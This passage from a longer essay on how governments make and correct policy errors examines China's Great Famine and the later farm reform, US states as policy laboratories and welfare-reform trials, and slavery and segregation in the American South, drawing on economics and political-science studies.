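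He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, trace the false reports to a purge. In 1957 Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Communist Party and then punished those who offered it. His Anti-Rightist Campaign branded nearly half a million people, many of them local officials, as "rightists". Criticism of grain procurement was one of the main grounds. Mao then launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and factory output rapidly. The remaining officials competed to announce record harvests, which the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, celebrated in hundreds of articles. Added up on their way to Beijing, the officials' figures overstated national grain output by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959.

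The state claimed 80 to 90 per cent of each area's surplus, so officials who had reported a surplus that did not exist had to deliver most of the reported amount. When they could not find the grain, they accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations. Between 1957 and 1959 the harvest fell by 13 per cent, while the amount the state took rose by 40 per cent.

China had about two thousand counties, but their reports, like the matching confessions that town councils extracted in 1348, were not independent. Every official was trying to please the same superiors. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the leadership of trouble in the countryside. Mao dismissed him, and the state ignored his warning when it procured grain that autumn.

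### Why more people died where more food grew

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to prevent mass starvation. In 19 provinces, the 1959 harvest left rural people with an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day after procurement. They needed about 1,900 for heavy work and healthy child development, and about 800 to stay alive, by a rough estimate. Because many people starved anyway, some places must have kept far less than others.

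During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, although we would expect the opposite. In normal years, the two had no clear relationship. Because official harvest figures were unreliable, Meng and colleagues estimated each harvest from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties, using the number of people born in each year who were still alive in 1990. Counties with better growing conditions had fewer survivors born in the famine years.

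Their explanation is that the government fixed quotas in advance. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so planners based each region's quota on harvests from at least two years earlier. They tried to take everything above what they thought the region needed, which meant taking a larger share of the harvest from productive regions.

Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Both regions' harvests are normal in four years out of five and 20 per cent smaller in the fifth. The government sets fixed quotas that would give all three places equal amounts of food in a year with an average harvest.

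| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Average harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Quota taken (−) or received (+) | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, region A grows the most food but is the only place that goes hungry. When harvests fall by 20 per cent, region A loses 50 tons and region B loses 34, but the quota stays the same. The total harvest is 336 tons, so if the government divided it equally, each place would get 112 tons and nobody would starve.

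False reports make this worse. If A's officials exaggerate and the government expects 260 tons instead of 240, it takes 119 tons from A under the same rule, leaving A with only 81 in a bad year.

To estimate the quota system's effect, Meng and colleagues compared each province's death rate with the gap between its expected and actual harvests. By a rough calculation, they attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths to the system, which leaves more than half to other causes.

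Estimates of the food supply also differ. In He and Wu's county data, average grain left after procurement fell below 165 kilograms per person during the famine, or about 1,600 calories a day. Meng and colleagues' figure for 1959 is 237 kilograms. If the lower figure is right, the overall shortage mattered more than Meng and colleagues suggest. But 1,600 calories is still twice their estimate of what people needed to survive, so uneven distribution probably still explains much of the famine.

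### Why places under the same orders differed

Death rates rose by about 30 per thousand people in Anhui and Sichuan provinces, but only modestly in Shanxi and Jiangxi. The researchers He and Wu suspected that officials took more grain where the purge had frightened them more. They compared the number of purge victims in 1,389 counties with later grain procurement and deaths.

A county with 226 victims was about 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to be left with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person. Its death rate during the famine was about 8 per cent higher. Counties with more victims were also more likely to have a record harvest reported in the *People's Daily*, though this link was weaker. Earlier political campaigns, which were unrelated to grain, had no similar relationship with deaths.

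Purges may have been harsher in counties that would have suffered badly in the famine anyway. To address this, He and Wu compared counties on either side of a front line from the civil war of the late 1940s. The Communists had already purged the northern side before 1950, so the purge of 1957 hit the southern side harder. In 1960 death rates just south of the line were about 22 per cent higher than just north of it. The two sides were similar in most other ways, but officials on the southern side may have been anxious to prove their loyalty for reasons unrelated to the purge.

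Ambition may have mattered as well as fear. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attributed about 17 per cent of the excess death rate to the political rank of provincial leaders, which affected how much they stood to gain from pleasing Beijing. But the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which published the study, warned in 2023 that possible errors make its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a different method and still found that rank affected procurement.

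China's localities varied mainly in how zealously their officials carried out the same policy. Peasants in the worst-hit areas could not move to places with milder officials, and those officials had no reason to publicize their restraint.

### Censorship or centralisation?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces elections risks losing office if it ignores it. China had neither safeguard in 1959. Sen contrasted China with India, which had no comparable famine after independence in 1947.

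This explanation overlaps with the one based on centralisation. A free press could have exposed the false harvest reports, and central procurement spread the damage they caused. Centrally planned economies account for over 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths, but the countries with the worst of these famines, including the Soviet Union and North Korea, also lacked free elections and a free press. Counting famines therefore cannot separate the two causes.

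Countries that are either centralised or undemocratic, but not both, would provide a better test. If Sen is right, a highly centralised democracy should escape famine, and a group of self-governing dictatorships should not. If centralisation matters more, we should see the opposite.

The Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people under British rule, supports Sen's argument. India's provinces ran much of their own food policy, and this division of authority made Bengal's shortage worse because several provinces restricted grain exports to protect their own supplies. A Calcutta newspaper then published photographs of the starving, which helped push the government into providing relief, although too late for most of the victims.

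China kept both censorship and centralisation after 1961 but had no further famine, which suggests that neither makes famine inevitable. Harvests per person fell by 5 to 10 per cent several times, less than the 15 per cent fall in 1959. By 1965 the state was taking about 10 per cent of the harvest, down from a peak of almost 30 per cent, so villages had more food in reserve when its forecasts were wrong.

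### The return to household farming

The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after most of the deaths. It let families cook at home and grow their own sweet potatoes, and sometimes ignored black markets. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew down its reserves and began importing more grain than it exported.

The party secretary of Anhui, one of the worst-hit provinces, went further and let households farm their own plots in return for a fixed delivery of grain. Most of the province's villages soon adopted the system. Mao tolerated this at first but stopped it in 1962. Collective farming continued for almost two more decades.

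In 1978, two years after Mao's death, a severe drought hit Anhui, and its new party secretary, Wan Li, allowed collectives to lend land to families to plant before winter. Some villages went further than he had approved. In Xiaogang, 18 farmers secretly agreed to divide the collective's land among themselves. They promised to meet the state's quota and to raise the children of any village leader imprisoned over the agreement. By the official account, the village's grain harvest more than tripled in 1979.

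National rules still banned household farming, and some officials in neighbouring provinces campaigned against Anhui's example. Wan Li protected the trials, and Zhao Ziyang, the party secretary in Sichuan, allowed similar ones there. In May 1980 Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, praised the results in Anhui. That September the central leadership permitted household farming in poor and remote areas, and in 1982 it endorsed the system for the whole country.

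About 1 per cent of the country's production teams, the smallest collective units, had switched by the end of 1979. The share rose to 14 per cent in 1980, 45 per cent in 1981, 80 per cent in 1982 and 98 per cent in 1983. The economist Justin Lin later credited the change with nearly half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984. Few policies in the earlier cases spread as quickly to so many people. But by the end, officials were also ordering villages that preferred collective farming to divide their land.

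### Experiments under a hierarchy

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls China's method "experimentation under hierarchy". According to *Institutionalized trial and error*, which summarises his account, local officials start most trials to solve a pressing problem or advance their careers, often with protection from someone more senior. The central leadership then selects promising trials as models and spreads them "from point to surface", from a few sites to the whole country. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) shows how a series of trials also helped reformers reorganise state-owned companies despite powerful opposition.

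Local policy trials require both local initiative and a central authority willing to permit them. Anhui had local initiative in both 1961 and 1978, and the main difference was who ruled in Beijing.

Trials remained common after the farm reform. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, tracked policies through 3.7 million documents and found that about 80 per cent of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 came from local governments. Nearly a quarter of these ideas eventually became national pilots or directives. However, adoption of a policy fell by about 40 per cent when the official who had created it left office, which suggests that policies spread partly because their creators advocated for them. Cities whose leaders were rivals for promotion were also less likely to copy each other.

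### How the government misread its trials

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examined 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions had begun or endorsed since 1980. About 54 per cent became national policy. The government rarely cancelled a failed experiment openly, so the others usually just stopped expanding.

China's planning commission says that test sites should be fairly representative of the country. Wang and Yang compared income per person at each experiment's sites with income in places that did not take part, and found that the sites were richer in 81 per cent of the experiments. The sites for simple trials were just as unrepresentative as those for complicated ones, so the need for places equipped to run complicated trials does not seem to explain the difference.

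Politics explains nearly half of the bias. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more experiments, and those who took part in successful ones were more likely to be promoted. When a ministry's new head had once worked in a province, the ministry assigned about 29 per cent more experiments there than before. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest, where a policy might have met the most resistance.

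Local officials then worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. For each additional experiment, a county spent about 5 per cent more in the relevant budget category, such as farming or infrastructure. Wang and Yang found no such increase in other counties when the policy became national.

A careful government would have allowed for this extra effort and for luck. Wang and Yang tested whether China's did by looking at counties that received unexpected income from land sales during a trial. This money could improve local results but was unrelated to the quality of the policy. If a county's land revenue doubled, the policy was still about 3 percentage points more likely to become national. A change of local leader during the trial had a similar effect if the new leader had more to gain from success.

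On average, a policy's effect on economic growth was 74 per cent smaller in the rest of the country than at the test sites. Growth was not the aim of every policy, so the policies did not necessarily lose three quarters of their promised benefits. Places most like the test sites gained most from new national policies, so the choice of sites tended to favour richer areas.

A reform that gave counties more control over their budgets shows how widening a trial can reveal harm. The first counties to try it were relatively rich, and they benefited, but the reform slowed growth in poorer counties that joined. The government never made the reform national, and Wang and Yang estimate that if it had, the gains and losses would have cancelled out.

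Wang and Yang did not compare these trials with a system that had none, and a biased trial may still be much better than imposing an untested policy on a billion people. Their findings show the limits of experiments that a single ruler controls. The same government decides which trials happen, where they take place and what counts as success. It can use trials to correct policies it is willing to question, but it can also stop any that would expose a mistake it wants to protect, as Mao did in 1962, whereas an independent state can continue a trial without its neighbours' permission.

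The central government can also change how much local variety it allows. Luo and colleagues found that after 2013, local governments adopted more policies from the centre and were twice as likely to copy its directives word for word. Officials had previously improved their chances of promotion by innovating, but now did so by complying quickly. Industrial policies imposed from above suited local economies less well. For example, central orders led to unprofitable wind farms in some provinces with little wind. Luo and colleagues estimate that the mismatch reduced output by 400 billion yuan a year, and that the costs of centralisation were more than four times its benefits. Local governments continued to run policy trials, but *Policy experimentation under pressure in contemporary China* argues that these became an obligation instead of a choice.

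### The four questions

During the famine, the government took grain that villages needed to survive. This was largely a factual error, because leaders overestimated the harvests. It also reflected the government's values, since it put cities and exports ahead of the people who grew the food and treated warnings as disloyalty. Collective farming was an error by the government's own standard of producing more food, although some leaders also valued it for its own sake.

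No province could opt out of grain procurement. Provinces with lower death rates had smaller gaps between expected and actual harvests, or officials who enforced the quotas less harshly. Collective farming covered nearly the whole country, and the few places that escaped it for a time either evaded the rules or had a provincial leader's protection.

The famine lasted about three years and killed at least 16.5 million people in a rural population of more than 500 million. Collective farming lasted about 25 years, and by the end of that period roughly 800 million people lived in the countryside.

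The central government ended the famine by reversing its own policies after the evidence had become overwhelming. Collective farming began to end when villagers disobeyed the rules, provincial leaders protected them and other places copied them. Beijing then ordered an end to it, which became possible only after Mao's death.

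## American states as policy laboratories

China's central government could stop any local trial that threatened a policy it wanted to keep. American states have their own elections and lawmaking powers, so they can usually try a policy without federal approval. People who favour leaving decisions to the states often call them laboratories, an image that comes from a Supreme Court case about licences to sell ice.

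### The Oklahoma ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma began to require a licence to make and sell ice. A state commission could refuse one if existing companies already met local demand. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. When a man named Liebmann started building a rival plant there without a licence, the company sued to stop him. The case reached the Supreme Court, and *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1932) contains the opinions.

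The Court ruled for Liebmann by six votes to two. Justice George Sutherland wrote that ice was an ordinary business, like baking or shoemaking, and that the law protected an existing company from competition. He added that Oklahoma could not justify the law by calling it an experiment, because the Constitution protects some liberties from state experiments. He cited precedents including a 1927 decision against a Texas law that barred Black voters from Democratic primary elections.

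Louis Brandeis, in dissent, thought Oklahoma's legislature had acted reasonably. Ice kept food from spoiling in a hot state with fewer than 40,000 household refrigerators for about 2.4 million people, and most towns already had only one supplier. He was much less sure that limits on competition could help end the Depression, and wrote that nobody knew. He saw this uncertainty as a reason to let governments experiment. He wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the ...".

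Brandeis eventually won most of the legal argument. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, the Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings that gave legislatures broad power over business effectively replaced it. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) points out that liberal and conservative justices alike now quote his sentence, usually without asking what a state needs to work as a laboratory. Opponents of federal limits on state AI laws also use the laboratory argument.

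Brandeis's claim that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country is true only if its policies don't affect other states. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of states that introduced lotteries partly because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. It adds that states may avoid adopting labour and environmental rules for fear that businesses will leave. Brandeis's sentence also leaves out the state's own residents, who may have had no say in the experiment, as Black Southerners had none in segregation.

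### Waiting for someone else to go first

A state that can copy its neighbours may do better to wait than to be the "courageous" state Brandeis described. In 1980 the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that politicians seeking re-election have little reason to take a risk when another state might take it for them. The economist Koleman Strumpf later compared this problem with that of a central government, which has to impose one policy everywhere.

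*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models how states wait for others to experiment. In one of its examples, each experiment has a one in three chance of success and costs a quarter of what success is worth. For example, suppose two identical states are considering a new job-training scheme. A trial costs $90 million, and a scheme that works is worth $360 million to each state that uses it. If one state's trial fails and the other's succeeds, the first can copy the second's scheme for free.

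A state on its own would run the trial, because a one in three chance of $360 million is worth $120 million, more than the trial costs. If its neighbour is already running a trial, a second one helps the state only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is two in nine, so the second trial is worth $80 million to the state that pays for it, less than it costs. But it is worth $160 million to the two states together, because both could use the result. The table shows what one state can expect to gain.

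| | Neighbour runs a trial | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| This state runs a trial | $110 million | $30 million |
| This state waits | $120 million | $0 |

Together the states gain $220 million if both run trials and $150 million if only one does, but each would still prefer to wait while the other runs a trial.

States can also respond by changing which schemes they try. In the example, waiting is no longer the better choice for a state if its neighbour's scheme suits it so badly that copying it would cost at least $90 million. States with different needs may choose schemes that different anyway. Similar states would have to do so deliberately, each choosing a scheme the other would not want, even if it doesn't suit its own needs very well either. Both then run trials, but they learn less from each other. Callander and Harstad conclude that a federation may do better if its states differ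 somewhat than if they are all alike.

A payment to the pioneer can solve the problem. If a state that copies a successful scheme has to pay its inventor more than $30 million, both states in the example prefer to run trials. A central government could also award a prize to the state whose policy spreads. Callander and Harstad also considered a central government that eventually imposes one state's policy on everyone, which gives states a reason to compete to have their own policy chosen. When there are many states, this arrangement does worse than leaving them alone. With 50 states, it could help only if each experiment had less than a 2 per cent chance of success.

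Federal funding has sometimes favoured states that waited over states that acted early. *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms*, a column in the magazine Governing, describes health reform bills that offered states more than 90 per cent of the cost of insuring newly eligible people. States that had already covered the same people through their regular programmes could not get the higher rate, and the federal share for those programmes averaged 55 per cent.

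### Can a central government experiment too much?

A central government can try different policies in different places. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in five years. They therefore asked how elections, rather than an inability to vary policy, would affect the number of experiments.

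Their model has three districts and two periods. Suppose a district gains 1 point per period from a policy that works, and loses 2 points in the first period from one that fails, after which it drops the policy. Other districts can copy a success in the second period. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, a district that experiments expects to lose 0.4 points and the other two expect to gain 0.4 each. The country as a whole would gain from the experiment, but no district would choose to run it.

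If the chance is only 30 per cent, the experimenting district expects to lose 0.8 points and the others to gain 0.3 each, so the country would be better off without the experiment. But a candidate for national office needs only two of the three districts and can win them by promising to run the experiment in the third. Cai and Treisman conclude that separate governments usually experiment too little and central ones too much. They also expect separate governments to duplicate each other's work, because each picks the most promising experiment, while a central government would try several.

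Cai and Treisman acknowledge that the model leaves out some advantages of local control. For example, local officials may know better which policies suit their district. The model also assumes that everyone within a district wants the same thing, so it cannot cover cases where a local majority experiments on a minority.

In both models, a new policy is a gamble. Real states often adopt new policies because their voters or politicians believe in them, even without a prize. Political disagreement can therefore produce plenty of variety even if nobody is trying to learn anything. But states that disagree about goals may also disagree about which results count as success.

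### Copying a programme that worked

In 1997 Congress created a programme to help states insure children in low-income families, and let them decide much of its design. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) studied how states changed these designs between 1998 and 2001. It paired each state with every other state in each year and tested whether a state was more likely to move towards another's policy if that policy was succeeding.

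Volden found that states copied successful programmes more often than failing ones, the same biased copying that helped the ten jurisdictions in the earlier example. Evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for changes that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when administrative agencies did. Callander and Harstad note another limit in these results, that successful policies spread between similar states.

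The states had unusually good conditions for learning because they were all running versions of the same programme at the same time, and nearly everyone wanted more children to have insurance. The Center for the Study of Federalism also treats this programme as a case of real learning, but warns that lawmakers sometimes copy a policy because it was popular with voters elsewhere, regardless of its other effects.

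### From neighbours to parties

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, collected the dates on which the 48 contiguous states adopted 602 policies between the 1950s and 2020. Most of the policies came from a database that political scientists had compiled, and 53 came from economics papers that measured their effects. The topics included education, crime, health, guns, voting and taxes.

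Large and rich states were no more likely than others to pass new laws first. California topped the ranking, but Connecticut was also near the top, and Texas and Florida were in the middle. Since 1990, laws that spread among Republican-voting states have more often started in one of them, and the same is true of Democratic-voting states.

To study how policies spread, DellaVigna and Kim took each state that had not yet adopted a policy, looked at the nearest third of the other states, and checked whether more of them had adopted it than would be expected by chance. For example, if 16 states have a law, about five of them would be among a state's 15 nearest by chance, so finding ten there would show that the law is spreading locally. They repeated the test for states with similar voting patterns, for states with similar populations and economies, and for states with the same party in control.

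The table converts their estimates into the increase in a state's odds of adopting a law in a given year when similar states have clearly taken it up. The last row covers states where one party holds the governorship and both houses of the legislature.

| States that have taken up the law | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest states | +43% | +52% |
| States that vote most similarly | +11% | +62% |
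| States under full control of the same party | no consistent link | +90% |

Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. Party control then became the better predictor, though nearness remained useful. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of a law that begins in California. Under the patterns of the 1990s, the law spread mainly through the West. Under those of the 2010s, it was more likely to reach the Northeast and less likely to reach Utah or Arizona.

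These figures do not prove that states were copying each other, since neighbours may adopt the same law because they have the same problem. The policy preferences of voters in Republican and Democratic states may also have diverged. DellaVigna and Kim checked this by adding survey data on voters' views and data on migration between states. The link with voting patterns weakened by nearly a third, but the link with party control hardly changed.

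They also looked at states where one party had just won full control. From 1990 on, such a state's yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned the new government's way rose by about 2 percentage points, relative to its chance of adopting one that leaned the other way. That is a large change, because the average chance of adopting a given policy in a year was about 5 per cent in the 2010s. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

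Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows the difference. When it began in January 1966, the federal government paid between 50 and 83 per cent of each state's costs. Twenty-six states joined within a year, 37 within two and nearly all within four, and how a state voted did not predict when it joined.

Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, states could extend Medicaid to adults earning up to 138 per cent of the poverty line. The federal government would pay the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and about 90 per cent after that. The terms were better than in 1966, but this time states joined along party lines. Republican states held back even though a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. Voters in several of them, including Idaho, Missouri and Oklahoma, later approved the expansion in ballot measures, correcting a decision that the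 example of other states had not changed.

DellaVigna and Kim also sorted the policies from the economics papers by whether the research had found them effective. They counted a policy as ineffective if it had no effect, a harmful effect or mixed effects. Party control became more important for the spread of both kinds. They had no measure of effectiveness for most of the 602 policies, so they could not say how much good results help a policy spread in general.

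Their data also leave out repeals, which they describe as rare. A state that adopted a policy, saw it fail and repealed it would therefore look the same as one that kept it. If repeals are rare, states may be better at adopting new policies than at dropping bad ones, although a legislature can also weaken a law by amending it or cutting its budget.

When states copy policies from other states run by the same party, they make fewer independent decisions. A mistake that appeals to one party can spread quickly through the states that party controls, while the other party's states avoid it. The mistake is therefore less likely to reach every state than if states copied each other at random, and many states remain for comparison. But the governments that adopted the mistaken policy, which most need to learn from the comparison, are also the least likely to trust it.

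### How rarely states run real experiments

Wiseman and Owen hold that a policy experiment needs a hypothesis, a difference in policy that can test it (planned or not), some control over other causes, data, a written record and repeated trials. They accept rough versions of each, but argue that much state policymaking doesn't meet even this looser standard.

State policy experiments are hard to learn from, partly because states differ in so many ways. Wiseman and Owen compare them to a laboratory with 50 research animals, no two of them the same. If a state changes its land-use rules during a boom and its neighbour tries different rules in a recession, it is hard to tell whether the rules or the economy made the difference. Randomly assigning policies to states would help, but it would conflict with state autonomy, which is meant to let states choose their own policies.

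States also have little reason to collect good evidence. Officials who have just persuaded a legislature that a policy will work gain little by finding out that it doesn't. Evaluation takes money from the programme, and much of the benefit of evaluating goes to other states. The data that states do collect are often hard to compare.

Many of Wiseman and Owen's best examples are therefore federal. To reduce soil erosion, the Department of Agriculture set up research stations in farming areas, where it tested ways of protecting the soil and showed them to farmers. It also studied how to persuade farmers to use them. A later programme, Jobs-Plus, used treatment and control groups to test ways of raising employment in public housing. Wiseman and Owen chose these cases to show that the federal government can run good experiments, so we cannot infer from them how often it does. They also argue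 against leaving experiments to any single level of government.

### Welfare reform

Welfare reform came closer to a real experiment than most state policymaking, largely because federal officials insisted on it. From 1935 to 1996, Washington and the states shared the cost of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which gave cash to poor families, most of them headed by single mothers. States set the payments, and in 1996 the maximum for a family of three was $120 a month in Mississippi but more than $600 in parts of the Northeast. Federal rules governed much of the rest of the program. After 1981, a mother who took a job soon lost about a dollar of aid for every dollar she earned, so low-paid work left her little better off.

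A 1962 law let federal officials waive welfare rules for states that wanted to test alternatives. From the late 1980s, officials usually required a randomised trial in return, with some families under the new rules and others under the old ones. Because both groups lived in the same places and faced the same economy, a trial could separate the effect of the new rules from other causes, which is very difficult when comparing one state with another.

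One well-known trial tested a welfare-to-work programme in six California counties. Over three years, single parents in the programme earned about 22 per cent more than the control group. In Riverside County, which pressed people to take a job quickly, they earned 49 per cent more. Los Angeles, where the programme had hardly raised earnings, rebuilt it on Riverside's model, and a later trial found clear gains there too. This fits Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories, although it happened between counties in one state. The case also shows the danger of copying early, because when economists followed the original families for nine years, Riverside's lead over counties that had put more emphasis on education had largely disappeared.

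By 1996 more than 40 states had waivers. Governors also had political reasons to want them. Wisconsin's Tommy Thompson became nationally famous for cutting the number of families on welfare and later ran the federal health department.

In August 1996 Congress replaced AFDC with fixed grants to the states. The new law required more recipients to work and set a five-year limit on federally funded aid for most families. Congress could draw on more than a decade of trials of work programmes, but most trials of time limits had not yet produced results.

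The number of people receiving aid fell from about 12 million to a little over 5 million in five years, and many more single mothers took jobs. It is hard to say how much of this the law caused, because the economy was booming and Congress had recently expanded a tax credit for low-paid workers. The law also covered the whole country, so no state remained under the old rules for comparison.

People also disagreed about what the reform was for. Minnesota tested a version that let families keep more of their benefits when they worked. It raised employment and reduced poverty but cost the government more than AFDC, so a state could call it a success or a failure depending on whether it wanted to reduce poverty or save money. For every 100 poor families with children, 68 received cash aid in 1996 and only about 21 in 2020. Whether this was progress depends on how much one thinks the government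 owes a family when the parents are not working, which no trial could settle.

### The four questions

The clearest mistake in Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the rule that cut a working mother's benefits by nearly as much as she earned. By the 1980s politicians in both parties wanted recipients to work, so the rule failed by their own standard and was mainly a factual error. How much to give a family without work was a question of values, and the 1996 welfare law may have replaced one error with another.

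States differed widely in what they paid, but none could avoid the earnings rule without a federal waiver. The California counties had more freedom in how they prepared people for work, and their different choices made it possible to learn from them.

The earnings rule lasted about 15 years in its strictest form. When AFDC ended, it had about 12 million recipients, roughly two thirds of them children, but the rule harmed only those who could otherwise have gained from work.

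Congress ended it by statute, after waivers had already relaxed it in many states. State trials provided part of the evidence, and governors who had copied each other's reforms provided much of the political pressure. Few poor families moved to another state for better terms, so exit played little part. As with household farming in China, local trials needed permission from above, and a national decision completed the change. But American governors answered to their own voters, and outside researchers ran many of the trials and published results that neither the states nor the federal government could easily suppress.

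## Slavery and segregation in the American South

Slavery and segregation lasted partly because they gave the people in charge what they wanted, whereas the welfare earnings rule failed by its makers' own standard. Slaveholders wanted cheap workers who could not leave, and the white governments that later ran the South wanted to keep Black people out of power. Both groups succeeded for generations, even though neighboring states had freer rules.

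A few white Southerners did compare the South's results with the North's. In 1857 Hinton Rowan Helper of North Carolina used census figures to argue that slavery had left the South poorer than the North and had harmed the white majority who owned no slaves. Southern authorities suppressed his book, and a North Carolina court convicted a minister for distributing it. Planters, who were among the richest people in the country, had little reason to act on his figures. Enslaved people, who had the most to gain from freer rules, could not vote.

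### Why reaching a free state was not enough

Under the Constitution, people who escaped from slavery did not become free by reaching a free state, which had to hand them over if their owner claimed them. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 put federal officers in charge of enforcing this. A federal commissioner decided each case without a jury or the captive's testimony. The commissioner earned $10 for sending the captive south but only $5 for releasing them, according to Milestone Documents' *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*.

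The Act also punished people who would not cooperate. A marshal who refused to carry out a warrant faced a $1,000 fine, and if a prisoner escaped, the owner could sue the marshal for the full value of the prisoner's labor. According to Access Genealogy's *Synopsis of the Law*, anyone who hid or helped a fugitive faced a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison and another $1,000 for each person lost.

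Pierre Bayle was safe in Rotterdam because French officials had no power there, but a Southern slaveholder could get federal help to recover a fugitive from a free state. In 1854, soldiers marched a fugitive named Anthony Burns through Boston to a ship bound for Virginia. Several Northern states passed "personal liberty laws" to protect people accused of being fugitives, for example by giving them a jury trial or closing state jails to slave catchers. The Supreme Court struck down one of these laws in 1842, and in 1859 it reversed a ruling by Wisconsin's highest court that the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was unconstitutional.

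Fugitives who wanted legal safety had to go on to Canada, which was under British rule. Slaveholders reported only about 800 successful escapes in the year before the 1860 census, or one for every 5,000 enslaved people. The count was surely incomplete, but escapes on this scale could not have made slavery unprofitable.

### Reconstruction and its reversal

The Civil War ended slavery in 1865, after at least 620,000 soldiers had died. During Reconstruction, which followed, Congress gave Black men the vote and stationed troops across the defeated states. The federal government was correcting the South from outside on a very large scale, and the results seem to have depended on how firmly federal officials enforced the changes.

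In *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?*, Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (2025) compared Southern counties by their access to federal troops and to offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, an agency that helped former slaves with schooling, work contracts and voting. Where the federal presence was stronger, more Black men voted, property taxes were higher and more Black children went to school. In the early twentieth century, Black residents of these counties were still more likely than those elsewhere to own a farm or home. The benefits were smaller in cotton-growing counties, where planters kept much of their economic power.

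The army and the Bureau did not choose their locations at random (larger garrisons, for instance, tended to be in counties with more Black residents), so the comparison cannot prove that enforcement caused the gains. But people at the time saw the same pattern. One Bureau commissioner wrote that "the wrongs increase just in proportion to the distance from the United States authorities".

Federal enforcement faded after a political bargain over the disputed presidential election of 1876. White Democrats regained control through terror and fraud, then kept it with literacy tests and poll taxes. Other Southern states copied the restrictions Mississippi adopted in 1890, so policy diffusion spread the error. The share of Mississippi's Black men registered to vote fell from over 90 per cent during Reconstruction to less than 6 per cent in 1892. Across the South, such restrictions cut turnout by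 62 per cent among Black voters and 26 per cent among white voters, according to figures cited in *The Political Economy of Segregated Schools* (Margo, 1990).

White voters gained more money for their schools. States gave counties money for every child, Black or white, and local school boards decided how to spend it. If three quarters of a county's pupils were Black, diverting one dollar from each of them gave each white pupil three extra dollars. Louisiana spent about 40 per cent as much on a Black pupil as on a white one in 1896, and about 30 per cent as much in 1902. *Returns to School Spending on Black Students*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that officials may have exaggerated the number of Black children to collect more money.

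### What the Great Migration changed

After slavery ended, Black Southerners could leave, though planters often tried to stop them. About six million moved to the North and West during the Great Migration, between 1910 and 1970, far more than the number of Huguenots who left France.

Most of the migrants earned more than they had in the South, and they could vote. Children who moved north in the first wave got about 0.8 more years of schooling than they would have in an average Southern destination. But *Estimating the Effect of School Quality on Mortality* (2021) cites research showing that migration shortened the migrants' lives. Later generations also lost some of the benefit. *Can you move to opportunity?* (Derenoncourt 2022) describes how white families left the neighbourhoods and schools where migrants arrived, while cities spent more on police and imprisoned more people. Derenoncourt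 attributes about 27 per cent of the gap in upward mobility between Black and white families in the urban North to changes caused by the migration.

Margo asked why Southern school boards spent anything on Black pupils once their parents had lost the vote. Part of his answer is that closing every Black school would have invited lawsuits, and charitable foundations paid some of the cost. Another part is that parents could move, which gave districts a reason to treat them better to keep them. When a school board in Wilson County, North Carolina, could not find a site for a Black school, at least a third of the best Black tenants and labourers left for other districts. Several white farmers then offered land for a school.

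The threat of leaving gave Black Southerners only limited influence. So few of them wanted to study law, for example, that a state lost little if those few went elsewhere. Better schools also made it easier for workers to leave the South, which gave employers a reason to keep the schools bad. Black schools improved somewhat in the 1920s, but the gap in spending between Black and white schools began to close across the region only in the 1940s, after the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had sued school authorities. Margo concluded that the ability to leave was a poor substitute for the vote.

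In *When Coercive Economies Fail*, Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020) studied the effects of exit using the spread of the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton. It entered Texas in 1892 and had reached most cotton-growing areas by the early 1920s. Wind and distance largely determined when it arrived in a county, so the timing had little to do with local politics. Many Black farm workers left the counties it damaged, which then had fewer lynchings, put up fewer Confederate monuments, and later had higher non-white voter registration.

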